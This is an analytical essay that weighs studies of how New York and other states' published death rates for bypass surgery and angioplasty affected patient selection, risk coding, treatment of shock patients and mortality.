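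Part of the apparent effect of report cards in the national comparison may just be a feature of the region. In data from the whole country, the ordinary gap between sicker and healthier patients is 4.9 percentage points, and report cards appear to add another 2.3. In data from only New York, Pennsylvania and the three nearby states, the ordinary gap is 5.5 points, and report cards appear to add only 1.6. The separate trend doesn't account for this regional difference, because it applies equally to sick and healthy patients.

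The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In the national comparison, sicker patients had at most 1.7 fewer angioplasties per hundred and about as many bypasses as before, yet about 2.1 more per hundred came back with heart failure. Even if everyone who missed an angioplasty had come back because of it, that wouldn't account for the whole increase. Dranove and colleagues call the effect large but plausible, and say that other changes in care, which they couldn't observe, probably contributed. Slower treatment might be one of them.

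The comparison with the three nearby states is easier to believe. In that comparison, sicker patients had about three fewer procedures per hundred people (one bypass and two angioplasties), and about 1.5 more per hundred came back with heart failure. One extra case for every two missing procedures seems high, but it is possible.

Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were probably healthier before surgery than they would have been without report cards, since the change appears in the raw averages and on both measures of sickness. Surgeons probably also refused some very sick patients. They admitted to being less willing to take them, and the comparison with nearby states supports this, though the number of operations lost was probably modest. It is plausible that sicker heart attack patients were harmed, but I would not put much weight on the exact figures, and the evidence that patients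 as a whole were worse off is weaker still.

 

These findings cover only the short run, because the data include at most four years of published scores. Dranove and colleagues warn that the longer-term effects could be large and positive, as weak surgeons stop doing bypasses and others invest in getting better. A narrative review published more than twenty years later, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), associates published scores with modest improvements in some outcomes and also with surgeons avoiding high-risk cases. It includes no formal assessment of how reliable each study was, so it doesn't do much to settle how large either effect is.

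### Did sick patients at least reach better hospitals?

Report cards could have helped sick patients by steering them to the best hospitals, and Dranove and colleagues found signs that some steering took place. After publication, how sick heart attack patients were varied less within each hospital in New York and Pennsylvania, with the spread narrowing by 2% to 5% relative to other states. One would expect this if sick patients were going to some hospitals and healthier patients to others.

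Sick patients seem to have become concentrated in teaching hospitals. On average, bypass patients at other hospitals in the two states were more than a tenth healthier than before by either measure, while those at teaching hospitals were about as sick as before. Heart attack patients at teaching hospitals were sicker than before, although this result is clear only when the researchers measure sickness by cost.

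Whether this counts as better matching depends on whether teaching hospitals are better. Dranove and colleagues used teaching status as a stand-in for quality because they couldn't observe quality directly and patient selection might have distorted the published death rates. Teaching hospitals may well be better at treating complicated patients, but a hospital can also end up with the sickest patients because others have refused them.

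If sicker patients really were matched to better hospitals, the harm to them is more surprising, because they should have received better care. Dranove and colleagues argue that the patients' delays and missed procedures outweighed any benefit from being in a better hospital.

### Scoring hospitals and scoring surgeons

A hospital can also choose which of its surgeons treats each patient, and that choice may depend on whether report cards score the hospital or individual surgeons. A hospital that wants a low death rate should give its sickest patients to its best surgeon. She may be happy to take them if only the hospital is scored. If she is scored too, each of those patients puts her own score at risk, which gives her a reason to object.

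Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, points out that publishing surgeons' names could instead improve the matching of patients to surgeons. If weak surgeons fear the scores most, they would become keener to hand their sickest patients to better colleagues.

Hospitals can match difficult cases to their most skilled surgeons when they want to. Zhang describes a New York hospital that reviewed its bypass programme after the report cards came out. Its best surgeon was so busy with planned operations that most of the urgent, difficult cases went to two colleagues without good training in adult heart surgery. The hospital hired another surgeon to take over some planned operations, gave its best surgeon more time for the difficult cases, and asked the other two to stop doing bypasses.

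To see whether this was typical, Zhang used the short period when New York had published scores for hospitals but not for surgeons. Zhang used hospital records from 1986 to 1993 to study bypass patients who arrived through the emergency department after a heart attack. These patients have little time to compare hospitals or surgeons, so any change in who operated on them probably came from the hospital or its surgeons.

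Zhang found no effect across the state. In Manhattan (which in this study includes Brooklyn), the sickest patients moved towards the better surgeons after the hospital scores came out, and this shift weakened once surgeons had scores too. Competition seems to explain part of this, since hospitals there faced more of it than hospitals elsewhere in New York.

The Manhattan result fits the idea that naming surgeons discourages good ones from taking hard cases, but the evidence is weak. When there is no overall effect, checking areas separately still has a fair chance of finding one somewhere by luck. The period with hospital scores alone lasted only about a year. Zhang also had to measure surgeons' quality by their published scores, which would overrate surgeons who avoided hard-to-measure risks. If the effect is real, it matters to patients, because Zhang found that matching patients to surgeons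 within hospitals improved results for high-risk patients and made no difference to the others.

### Counting patients by illness

Dranove and colleagues think the report cards may have failed partly because they covered only patients who had surgery, so a patient the surgeon refused didn't affect the surgeon's score. If the state instead scored hospitals on everyone who arrived with a heart attack, a refused patient who died would still count against the hospital, and refusing patients would no longer be an easy way to improve the score.

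California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness during the study period. Dranove and colleagues found no reliable sign that doctors in those two states changed whom they operated on, and the share of heart attack patients who came back with heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states without bypass report cards. This is encouraging, but California's report cards took effect only in 1994, the last year of the data. Both states also relied on less detailed discharge records, so doctors may have paid little attention to the scores.

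## Did deaths fall because surgery improved or because the counting changed?

When doctors complained about report cards, New York's health department replied that fewer bypass patients were dying. Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, studied all 57,187 patients who had a bypass and no other heart surgery in the state from 1989 to 1992. The risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The researchers believed that the reporting programme had played "a significant role" in the fall. They weren't neutral, since Hannan and his co-author Mark Chassin later helped write the department's defence of the programme.

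The raw death rate fell by only 21%. The adjusted rate fell further because hospitals were recording their patients as sicker. Since the adjusted rate is the raw rate divided by patients' recorded risk, the two published rates are enough to work out how much the recorded risk rose:

| | 1989 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw death rate | 3.52% | 2.78% | −21% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 4.17% | 2.45% | −41% |
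| Recorded risk (average for the period = 1) | 0.84 | 1.13 | +34% |

If recorded risk had stayed at its 1989 level, the adjusted rate would have fallen only to about 3.3%. The rest of the fall, roughly half, comes from patients looking sicker on paper. (Doing the sum in the other order, with the change in risk first, makes it about 60%.)

The fall in raw deaths is too large to be due to chance. Roughly 100 fewer patients died a year than would have died at the 1989 rate, based on an average of about 14,300 operations a year.

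### Sicker patients or fuller records?

Surgeons had improved more than the raw figures suggest if patients really were a third riskier in 1992. But hospitals may merely have started recording more of their patients' risk factors, in which case half of the reported improvement came from the change in record-keeping.

Suppose a hospital does 1,000 operations a year and 30 patients die, in a state where the average death rate is 3%. The model gives most patients a 2.7% risk of dying, and a 5.7% risk if the hospital has recorded chronic lung disease. (These numbers are invented.) The hospital then starts recording lung disease more often:

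| | Patients recorded with lung disease | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 24.3 + 5.7 = 30 | 30 | 3.0% |
| After | 250 | 20.25 + 14.25 = 34.5 | 30 | about 2.6% |

The adjusted rate has fallen by 13%, although the same number of patients died.

Green and Wintfeld raised this objection in 1995, noting that New York's hospitals recorded certain risk factors much more often after reporting began. Chronic illnesses don't usually become much more common in two or three years, so the natural explanation for a sudden jump is that hospitals were recording them more fully.

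Hannan and colleagues tested their model by sorting patients into ten levels of risk and comparing predicted with actual deaths at each level. They found no significant differences. This shows that the recorded conditions predicted deaths, but it doesn't rule out a change in recording. Suppose hospitals recorded half of their lung disease cases in 1989 and all of them by 1992. A single model for the whole period would predict too few deaths in 1989 and too many in 1992. These errors could largely cancel out when the researchers pooled the years, and the trend would look as if surgeons had improved.

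The state's annual reports are less vulnerable to this, because statisticians refit the model to each year's patients, which makes expected deaths across the state equal actual deaths. If every hospital records twice as much lung disease, the model gives lung disease less weight and the state's average adjusted rate stays the same. A hospital gains only by recording more than its rivals, so each has a reason to record as much as the others do.

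The state checks hospital data against medical records, and the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative* page describes these checks as rigorous. They can catch a hospital that invents lung disease, because the patient's chart won't support the diagnosis. But a hospital that overlooked real cases in 1989 and recorded them in 1992 will pass. To find out how much of the trend came from better recording, auditors would have to recode the 1989 charts as thoroughly as the later ones.

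The previous-year hospital costs that Dranove and colleagues collected offer a rough outside check. Among elderly bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, these costs were 7% lower in 1994 than in 1990. It would be surprising if New York's patients had become a third more likely to die without their earlier hospital bills rising. It is possible, though, because bills are a crude measure of sickness, and these cover a slightly different period, combine two states and leave out everyone under 65.

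Much of the rise in recorded risk probably came from changes in record-keeping. Hospitals were not necessarily lying, and fuller records may even protect patients. Shine (2012) argues in *Risk-Adjusted Mortality* that documentation affects the ratio of actual to expected deaths more than quality does. If a hospital fails to record its patients' illnesses, its expected deaths will be too low, and it may be tempted to turn away very ill patients. Shine therefore proposes a spreadsheet to help hospitals find the conditions they are not recording.

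Fuller recording can't explain any of the 21% fall in raw deaths, however.

### Deaths were falling elsewhere too

Bypass surgery may have been improving across the country in these years, with or without report cards. *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) tested this by comparing the mortality trend in Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting of outcomes, with published results from New York and northern New England. The Massachusetts data covered patients who had surgery in 1990, 1992 and 1994. According to Cutler and colleagues, the fall in New York's mortality between 1990 and 1992 was not significantly different from the fall in Massachusetts.

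The comparison with Massachusetts weakens the case that report cards caused New York's whole decline in deaths. But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and chance has more influence on Massachusetts's figures because it is a much smaller state. The comparison also starts in 1990, a year after New York's hospitals began sending in their data, so it would miss any improvement they had already made because the state was measuring them.

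The national figures are more favorable to New York. *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes* says that Peterson's group, whose Medicare study had found no loss of access to surgery, reported a 33% fall in deaths after bypass in New York and a 19% fall nationwide. According to California Healthline, the study also found that New York had the lowest risk-adjusted bypass mortality of any state in 1992. Because the study used Medicare data, fuller recording on New York's own forms can't explain its result.

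If New York would otherwise have followed the national trend, that trend explains 19 points of the 33-percentage-point fall. If New York would have followed Massachusetts, the Massachusetts trend may explain the whole fall. It's hard to choose between these comparisons because the national figures are less noisy, but Massachusetts may be the better match for New York.

Evidence from other places doesn't settle the question. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, reports that mortality fell by about 0.22 percentage points every six months in Cleveland, where local hospitals took part in a public reporting programme. That decline was not statistically distinguishable from the one in the rest of Ohio. Massachusetts began publishing bypass results in 2002, and Newswise's *Mandatory Public Reporting of Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting Associated with Better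 Patient Outcomes* (2018) reports that researchers there associated 13 years of reporting with better outcomes than the national ones. But Massachusetts had kept pace with New York in the early 1990s without any report cards, so its later success may have had other causes.

### What happened at the hospitals with bad scores?

Some hospitals did change how they worked. Dziuban and colleagues (1994) described one that improved after New York cited it for significantly poor results. They thought its doctors had acted out of concern for their patients and their own reputations. The hospital in Zhang's example took two surgeons off bypass operations and gave the difficult cases to its best surgeon. These cases show that a bad score can lead to better care, but hospitals that did nothing, or quietly turned sick patients away, are less likely to publish accounts of it.

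Cutler and colleagues studied all of New York's bypass hospitals from 1991 to 1999. They compared each hospital's adjusted death rate before and after the state first flagged it for high mortality, allowing for statewide changes from year to year. In the year after the flag, the rate fell by 1.2 percentage points. Flagged hospitals had averaged 3.82% beforehand, against 2.55% for all hospitals, so the fall removed nearly all of the gap. The improvement lasted about three years. After that, the estimated improvement was half as large and could have been due to chance.

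The flagged hospitals don't seem to have lowered their death rates by refusing sick patients. They lost about five low-risk patients a month and no high-risk ones, so their remaining patients were sicker on average.

Luck is a more serious problem for this result. The state flags a hospital if chance alone would produce a death rate that high less than about 2.5% of the time. With 30 equally good hospitals, luck would flag about three every four years, and their death rates would fall afterwards whatever they did. The long delay before publication reduces this problem a little, because a flag usually rests on deaths from two or three years earlier. An unlucky hospital's death rate has often returned to normal before its flag appears, and Cutler and colleagues count those normal months as "before". But they also count the unlucky months as "before", which makes the later improvement look larger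 than it was.

The hospitals might also have started recording more risk factors after they were flagged. Cutler and colleagues used one set of risk factors and weights for all nine years, so a hospital that did this would appear to improve. In Cleveland, Baker and colleagues (2003) found no such recovery. For the six conditions they studied, including heart attacks and pneumonia, whether the programme had marked a hospital as an outlier made no significant difference to how its death rates changed.

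Most of the fall in New York's bypass death rate must have come from hospitals that the state never flagged, even if the whole improvement at the flagged hospitals was real. If the flagged hospitals did a tenth of the state's bypasses, which is a guess, cutting their death rate by 1.2 points would lower the state's rate by 0.12 points. The raw rate fell by 0.74 points between 1989 and 1992.

### Weak surgeons left

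Report cards could also save lives by driving out bad surgeons. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* shows that the surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report card. According to MDedge, 20% of surgeons in the worst quarter stopped doing bypasses, compared with 5% of the rest.

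A rough calculation shows that these departures had a small effect on the state's death rate. A fifth of the worst quarter is 5% of all surgeons. Even if they did 5% of the operations, had the same adjusted death rate as the worst tenth of surgeons (3.20%), and all their patients moved to surgeons in the best tenth (1.58%), the state's rate would fall by only about 0.08 percentage points. That is roughly a tenth of the fall in the raw death rate between 1989 and 1992. Several rounds of departures would have a larger effect, and the gap between good and bad surgeons may have been wider in the early years.

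The death rate would also have fallen as surgeons who seldom operated left, since a larger share of such surgeons' patients died in New York. But some of those who left were presumably close to retirement anyway, and others may have been good surgeons who had an unlucky year.

### Did patients and their doctors use the scores?

Patients seem to have made a little use of surgeons' published death rates. Mukamel and colleagues compared elderly Medicare patients who had a bypass in 1991, before surgeons' scores could have had much influence, with those who had one in 1992. They found that a higher published death rate reduced a surgeon's odds of treating a patient by about 7% to 8%. Patients also gave less weight to a surgeon's price and years of experience, which they had apparently been using to judge quality. People from richer and better-educated neighbourhoods were more likely to have a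 surgeon with a low death rate. Black patients responded to the scores as much as white patients did.

Referring doctors, by contrast, kept sending patients to the same surgeons. Their habits don't seem to have changed much even when they had many years of results to judge by. In a survey of New York cardiologists after 20 years of reporting, 94% knew about the report cards, but the scores rarely influenced their referrals (survey by Brown, Epstein and Schneider, described in KevinMD, 2014). Managed care insurers didn't use the scores to choose which hospitals to contract with either, according to another study by Mukamel's group that Cutler and colleagues cite.

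Researchers disagree about whether good scores brought in more patients overall. Mukamel and Mushlin (1998) found that hospitals and surgeons with better results gained market share faster. A later study of the report cards' predictive accuracy found no link between performance and market share. Cutler and colleagues found that hospitals flagged for low mortality gained no clear advantage.

Patients who switched hospitals can explain almost none of the decline. A flagged hospital lost about 60 patients a year. If each of them moved from a hospital with a 3.82% death rate to one with the average rate of 2.55%, that would prevent less than one death a year. The true number was probably lower, since most of these patients were low-risk.

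### Why would surgeons improve if patients barely reacted?

Surgeons may have disliked finding out that they were worse than their colleagues. In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, Kolstad (2013) studied surgeons in Pennsylvania to try to separate this motive from the wish to attract patients.

In Kolstad's model, a surgeon keeps improving until the effort outweighs the gains, which are extra income from new patients and the satisfaction of doing well compared with other surgeons. Before the report cards, a surgeon knew how many of his patients had died but not how many would have died under someone else. He couldn't tell whether he was good or whether his efforts to improve had worked, so he got little satisfaction from trying. Publication could therefore make him try harder even if no patient saw his score.

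To measure the financial motive, Kolstad used patients' choices to estimate how much they valued a surgeon's quality. He then simulated how much extra demand each surgeon could expect from improving once the scores were public. Some surgeons had far more to gain than others, depending on the patients and competitors around them. To measure the other motive, he estimated how much the report card changed surgeons' beliefs about their own and their peers' quality.

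Surgeons with more money at stake improved more, but the effect was small, lowering Pennsylvania's risk-adjusted death rate by an extra 3%. Surgeons' response to learning their own standing was about four times as large.

Kolstad also checked whether surgeons had merely found healthier patients. He saw signs that they were selecting patients on conditions that the state recorded but left out of its model, as one would expect if they were trying to beat the risk adjustment. But these conditions affected deaths much less than the ones in the model, so this selection couldn't account for the improvement. The check covered only recorded conditions, so it can't rule out selection on things that only the surgeon could see.

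Kolstad infers that public release matters less than economists had assumed, and that detailed clinical reports for surgeons may be more useful than simple ones for patients. This goes a little too far, because he counts every motive other than money as intrinsic, including the wish to rank well. That puts a surgeon who improves because he is embarrassed in front of his colleagues, or because his name was in the newspaper, in the same group as one who would have improved after reading a private letter. The results show that money wasn't the main motive, but not that confidential scores would have worked as well.

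### How much of the fall was better surgery?

On Peterson's figures, elderly New Yorkers' death rate after a bypass ended up about 17% lower than if it had followed the national trend. Some of this came from operating on healthier people. Dranove and colleagues estimate that bypass patients' sickness fell by about 4% to 5%, and if deaths fell in proportion, that leaves a reduction of about 13%. As a rough estimate, the reporting programme may therefore have prevented about one in eight of the deaths that would otherwise have followed surgery, mainly by prompting surgeons and hospitals to improve. Kolstad's two effects in Pennsylvania add up to a similar figure, about 15%, though both the state and the method were different.

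The true figure could easily be much lower or higher. It could be close to zero if Massachusetts is the right comparison, or more than a quarter if New York's patients really did become as much sicker as the records suggest. None of these figures include people who never had surgery, so fewer deaths after bypass can be consistent with Dranove and colleagues' conclusion that the report cards made patients worse off in the short run.

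It is also unclear how much of the improvement required publication. *Cardiac Surgery Report Cards* raises the possibility that hospitals' internal quality programmes brought deaths down, rather than public disclosure. The best example of such internal work is northern New England, where surgeons and hospitals shared their results with one another and looked for the causes of the differences. They found that 80% of the variation between surgeons came from patients whose hearts pumped too little blood after the operation. Most of the patients who died this way had hearts that pumped normally before surgery, so the surgeons concluded that they were failing to protect the heart muscle during the operation and began to study which steps were at fault. The region tied with New York for the lowest bypass mortality in the country, according to Relias Media's *Cutting bypass variation, collaborative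 saves lives*.

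## What happened when angioplasty was reported and the sickest patients were left out of the count?

By the mid-1990s, New York was also publishing the patient death rates of cardiologists who perform angioplasty, a procedure that opens blocked heart arteries. Many patients schedule the procedure, but others have it during a heart attack. These emergencies show more clearly than planned surgery whether published scores make doctors turn patients away.

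One reason is that a few patients account for most of the deaths. *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* (Zimmet, 2016) gives death rates of about 0.6% for planned angioplasty, nearly 5% for the most urgent type of heart attack, and more than 40% for patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood. At those rates, a cardiologist who treats 97 planned cases and three patients in shock can expect about 0.6 deaths in the first group and 1.2 in the second, so the three patients in shock account for about two-thirds of the expected deaths.

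Risk adjustment gives a cardiologist credit for treating patients in shock, but an error in the model hurts her rating far more with a shock patient than with a planned one. If the model puts a patient's risk of death at 40% and the true risk is 60%, the difference of 0.2 deaths equals the total the model predicts for 33 planned patients.

A refusal can also do the patient more harm than in bypass surgery. Zimmet thinks the patients at greatest risk have the most to gain from angioplasty. A patient who needs a planned bypass can look for another surgeon after a refusal, but one in shock may have only hours, so a refusal is more likely to mean no procedure at all.

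### Did cardiologists avoid the sickest patients?

Narins, Dozier and colleagues (2005), in *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making*, surveyed all 186 cardiologists in New York's latest angioplasty report. They used an anonymous one-page questionnaire, and 120 replied, according to HealthDay's *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients*. Robeznieks (2005) reports that almost 80% agreed that the published death rates had influenced their decisions about angioplasty for high-risk patients. Even if everyone who didn't reply would have disagreed, about half of the 186 cardiologists would have agreed.

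But "influenced" could mean anything from a moment's hesitation to a refusal. Narins, who performed angioplasties himself, didn't think any doctor would openly refuse a patient because a death would look bad, but he thought the score might still play a part at the back of a doctor's mind.

Moscucci, Eagle and colleagues (2005), in *Public reporting and case selection for percutaneous coronary interventions*, looked at whom doctors treated. They compared 69,048 angioplasty patients at 34 New York hospitals with 11,374 at eight hospitals in Michigan, which had no public reporting:

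| | New York | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated for a heart attack | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| Patients in cardiogenic shock | 0.38% | 2.56% |
| Deaths in hospital | 0.83% | 1.54% |

The difference in deaths disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were. Treating fewer patients in shock could alone account for it. If 40% of shock patients die, reducing their share of all patients treated by 2.2 percentage points lowers the raw death rate by about 0.9 points, which is more than the gap between the two states.

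Refusals alone probably don't explain why Michigan's share of shock patients was almost seven times New York's. Moscucci's group counted only people who had an angioplasty. *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016) covered everyone in hospital with a heart attack and shock, whether or not they had the procedure. Between 2002 and 2005, 31% of these patients had an angioplasty in New York, compared with 41% of similar patients in Michigan. This gap is large enough to matter but far smaller than sevenfold. The eight Michigan hospitals may also have attracted unusually sick patients, or the two databases may have defined shock differently.

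### Reporting states and their neighbours

*Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) used Medicare records for about 98,000 heart attack patients to compare New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published results, with seven nearby states that didn't. In 2010, 37.7% of heart attack patients in the reporting states had an angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in the others. Among patients with shock or cardiac arrest, the figures were 41.5% and 46.7%.

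These gaps could have existed before anyone published a score. Massachusetts offers a way to check, because it started reporting during the study. The table gives the share of patients who had an angioplasty:

| | Before Massachusetts reported | Afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All heart attack patients** | | | |
| Massachusetts | 40.6% | 41.1% | +0.5 |
| Non-reporting states | 41.8% | 45.6% | +3.8 |
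| **Patients with shock or cardiac arrest** | | | |
| Massachusetts | 44.2% | 43.9% | −0.3 |
| Non-reporting states | 36.6% | 44.8% | +8.2 |

Joynt and colleagues found that both differences in the trends were statistically significant. But doctors in Massachusetts kept doing angioplasty at about the same rate, while doctors elsewhere did more. Fear of a bad score may have held the Massachusetts doctors back, or the other states may have been catching up, since Massachusetts had been treating a larger share of its shock and arrest patients to begin with.

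Joynt and colleagues found no difference in deaths among all heart attack patients between reporting and non-reporting states. The American College of Cardiology's commentary, *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention With Utilization and Outcomes* (2012), suggests several reasons. Some patients may have had bypass surgery instead, which became more common as angioplasty declined. Doctors may have been withholding angioplasty from people it couldn't save. Or doctors in reporting states may have recorded their patients' illnesses more fully, which lowers adjusted death rates.

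The harm could also be too small to notice in the overall death rate. Five fewer patients in every hundred had an angioplasty. If one in ten of the patients who went without it died as a result, the death rate among all heart attack patients would rise by only half a percentage point, which other differences between the states could easily hide.

Another team, including the cardiologists Stephen Waldo and Robert Yeh, did find more deaths. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they compared about 84,000 heart attack patients in New York, Massachusetts and six nearby states between 2005 and 2011. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, says the odds of an angioplasty for patients with shock or cardiac arrest were 42% lower in the two reporting states. Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues (2019) report in *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of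 Mechanical Circulatory Support* that the study also found higher hospital mortality there.

Deaths in hospital are a doubtful basis for comparing states, though, because they depend on how long patients stay. In Singh's data, shock patients stayed a median of 12 days in New York and Massachusetts and 9 days in the neighbouring states. With longer stays, more patients in New York and Massachusetts would die before going home, even if the same proportion eventually died in both groups of states.

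### Leaving shock out of the count

New York tried to remove the incentive by leaving some patients in cardiogenic shock out of its published angioplasty results. Healio's *Rates of invasive treatment for cardiogenic shock lag in NY despite change* (2016) describes how the exclusion began as a trial in 2006 and became permanent in 2008. If doctors had been avoiding these patients for fear of a bad score, they should have treated more of them after the change.

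McCabe and colleagues (2016) tested this on 45,977 heart attack patients in shock, a quarter of them in New York. They compared 2002–2005 with 2006–2012, and New York with Massachusetts, Michigan, New Jersey and California. Zimmet reports that the share of these patients in New York who had an angioplasty rose from 30.5% to 39.7%. After adjustment, the chance of getting one rose by 28% in New York and by 9% in the other states. If New York would otherwise have followed the other states, about six of the nine extra angioplasties per hundred patients were due to leaving these patients out of the count.

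Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) notes that Massachusetts, which was in the comparison group, also published its results. If reporting held down treatment there, the comparison group's rise was smaller than it would otherwise have been, which makes New York's gain look too big.

The in-hospital death rate among New York's shock patients fell from 47.1% to 35.5%, a drop of 11.6 percentage points. The extra angioplasties can't explain all of this. About nine more patients in every hundred had the procedure, so even if all of them would have died without it and survived with it, the rate would have fallen by only about nine points. The death rate fell in the other states as well.

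Changes in diagnosis could also explain some of the fall. Once a diagnosis of shock could take a patient out of the score, hospitals had a reason to look for it in milder cases. Adding milder cases would raise the treatment rate and lower the death rate among "shock" patients, even if every patient got the same care as before.

Bangalore and colleagues reached a less encouraging result. They matched 1,063 shock patients in New York with 1,063 similar ones in Michigan. These are the shares who had an angioplasty:

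| | 2002–2005, shock counted | 2006–2007, trial exclusion | 2008–2011, permanent exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |
| Gap in points | 10.1 | 12.8 | 17.1 |

New York's angioplasty rate rose by almost ten points after the state left the sickest patients out of its report cards, but Michigan's rose by almost seventeen without any change in reporting rules. On these figures, New York fell further behind. The gap stayed about the same on a broader measure that also counts bypass surgery and diagnostic catheterization.

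McCabe's study had about ten times as many New York patients as Bangalore's, so its estimate is less affected by chance. The widening gap in Bangalore's sample could be partly luck. The exclusion probably got some more patients treated, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and New York still treated a smaller share of its shock patients than states without reporting did.

### Why did the gap remain?

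Both groups suspected that cardiologists were still afraid, and a later survey supports them. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that almost two-thirds of the cardiologists who responded in New York and Massachusetts admitted avoiding an angioplasty at least twice because a bad outcome might hurt their published results. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018) quotes the survey's lead author, Daniel Blumenthal, as saying that reporting continued to make doctors avoid risk despite the reforms.

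But New York's treatment rate may have been low for reasons unrelated to its report cards, as a second exclusion suggests. In 2010 the state began leaving out selected patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe, Waldo and colleagues, 2017) covers 26,379 people with a heart attack and cardiac arrest in New York and several other states. New York's patients were 21% less likely to have an angioplasty than those in the other states before the change and 18% less likely afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The exclusion made no detectable difference to deaths either.

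If fear of the score explained the whole gap, excluding these patients should have narrowed it. The fact that the gap persisted doesn't rule fear out, because the exclusion covered only some arrest patients and cardiologists may not have trusted it to protect them. But the persistent gap is weaker evidence of fear than it first appears. Exclusions also affect how to read the comparisons between states, because New York was already leaving many shock patients out of the count in 2010, the year of Joynt's main comparison, and in most of the years that Waldo's team studied.

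### Who counts as too sick to count?

New York excluded only patients with "refractory" shock, meaning shock that persists despite treatment, and still counted those with less severe shock. Singh and colleagues point out that reviewers can decide afterwards that a patient's shock wasn't refractory. A cardiologist who takes a dying patient therefore can't be certain that the death won't count.

By documenting the shock, a doctor can improve the chances that the patient is left out of the count. One accepted way is right heart catheterization, which means threading a tube into the heart to measure pressures there. Zimmet describes Bangalore's finding that this test was becoming less common among heart attack patients overall, but became significantly more common among shock patients after the exclusion began. The measurements may help doctors treat some of these patients, but others may have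 had an extra invasive test mainly to keep them off the scorecard.

A hospital could also sort borderline patients after learning who died. Suppose it does 190 ordinary angioplasties, with two expected deaths, and ten on patients in borderline shock, each with a correctly estimated 30% risk. Two of the first group die and three of the second. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Actual ÷ expected |
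|---|---|---|---|
| All ten shock patients count | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1.0 |
| The hospital gets the three who died excluded | 2 + 2.1 = 4.1 | 2 | about 0.5 |

The hospital's adjusted death rate halves with no change in care. None of these studies shows that hospitals did this. Requiring measurements from before the procedure would make it harder, but would also give doctors a reason to do the extra catheterization.

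Exclusion has another drawback, even if everyone applies it honestly. A hospital that treats shock badly no longer gets a bad score for it, so its shock patients lose whatever protection the report card gave them.

### Were doctors also using fewer heart pumps?

Fear of a bad score might also affect other treatments for shock. Singh and colleagues studied mechanical support, which includes balloon pumps, other small pumps that doctors insert through an artery, and machines that do the heart's work. They compared New York and Massachusetts with five nearby states, using 13,043 hospital stays for shock between 2005 and 2011. After they matched similar patients, 32.2% received mechanical support in the reporting states and 36.4% in the others.

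The paper's headline result is 50% lower odds of support in the reporting states, but the matched percentages imply odds only about 17% lower. Most of the headline effect therefore comes from a further statistical adjustment. That is a reason for caution, because matching should already have accounted for most of the differences between the patients.

A simpler explanation is that patients in the reporting states had fewer bypass operations, which could account for the whole gap in mechanical support even if doctors there were just as willing to use pumps outside the operating theatre. The researchers counted the heart-lung machine, which surgeons commonly use during open-heart operations, as mechanical support. In the matched groups, only 10.1% of patients in the reporting states had bypass surgery, compared with 18.5% elsewhere.

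The results for deaths are also weak evidence of harm. Shock patients as a whole had 19% higher odds of dying in hospital in the reporting states, but this comparison has the same problem of longer stays. The odds did not differ among those who had also had a heart attack, the group most likely to need an angioplasty.

### Scoring hospitals for emergencies

Becker's Hospital Review's *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician level reports* says that the state later decided to leave emergency angioplasties out of cardiologists' individual results, starting with the report on 2018–2021, but keep them in hospitals' results. The state defined an emergency as a heart attack or cardiac arrest in the 24 hours before the procedure, or shock that wasn't refractory. It made the change after complaints that doctors were avoiding high-risk patients and upcoding, and planned to assess the effects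 over four years.

This is better than leaving emergencies out altogether, because a hospital that handles them badly can still get a bad score. A single death also affects a hospital's score less than a cardiologist's. But a manager who worries about the hospital's score could still press doctors to refuse a patient. The 24-hour limit also gives cardiologists a reason to care about the recorded time of a heart attack.

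The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, the main American professional body for heart surgeons, also rates hospitals' surgical programmes with one, two or three stars. Its bypass rating combines deaths with major complications and whether surgeons followed recommended practice, so it depends less on a few deaths. Leivaditis and colleagues report that about 95% of American heart surgery programmes take part in the society's database. But publishing the stars is voluntary, so a programme that expects a poor rating can keep it private.

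### Did British doctors behave differently?

Britain went further than most countries in naming individual doctors. Heart surgeons in England had published a national audit since 1994, first on paper and later online, and *The Guardian* used freedom of information law to publish some results in 2006. Surgeons could decline to take part until 2013, when participation became compulsory in ten medical specialties, according to *Professional autonomy and surveillance* (Exworthy, Gabe and colleagues, 2019). A consultant's published death rate includes operations by the junior surgeons he or she supervises.

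Exworthy and colleagues interviewed five surgeons at one English hospital between 2008 and 2010, along with managers and national officials. They found grudging acceptance more often than open resistance. One senior surgeon said that he never looked at his figures and that their publication had not affected him. Senior surgeons kept some control over the data by checking them before managers received them. Five surgeons at a hospital that adopted online reporting early can't show how the whole profession behaved, but their attitude was very different from the fear that New York's cardiologists described.

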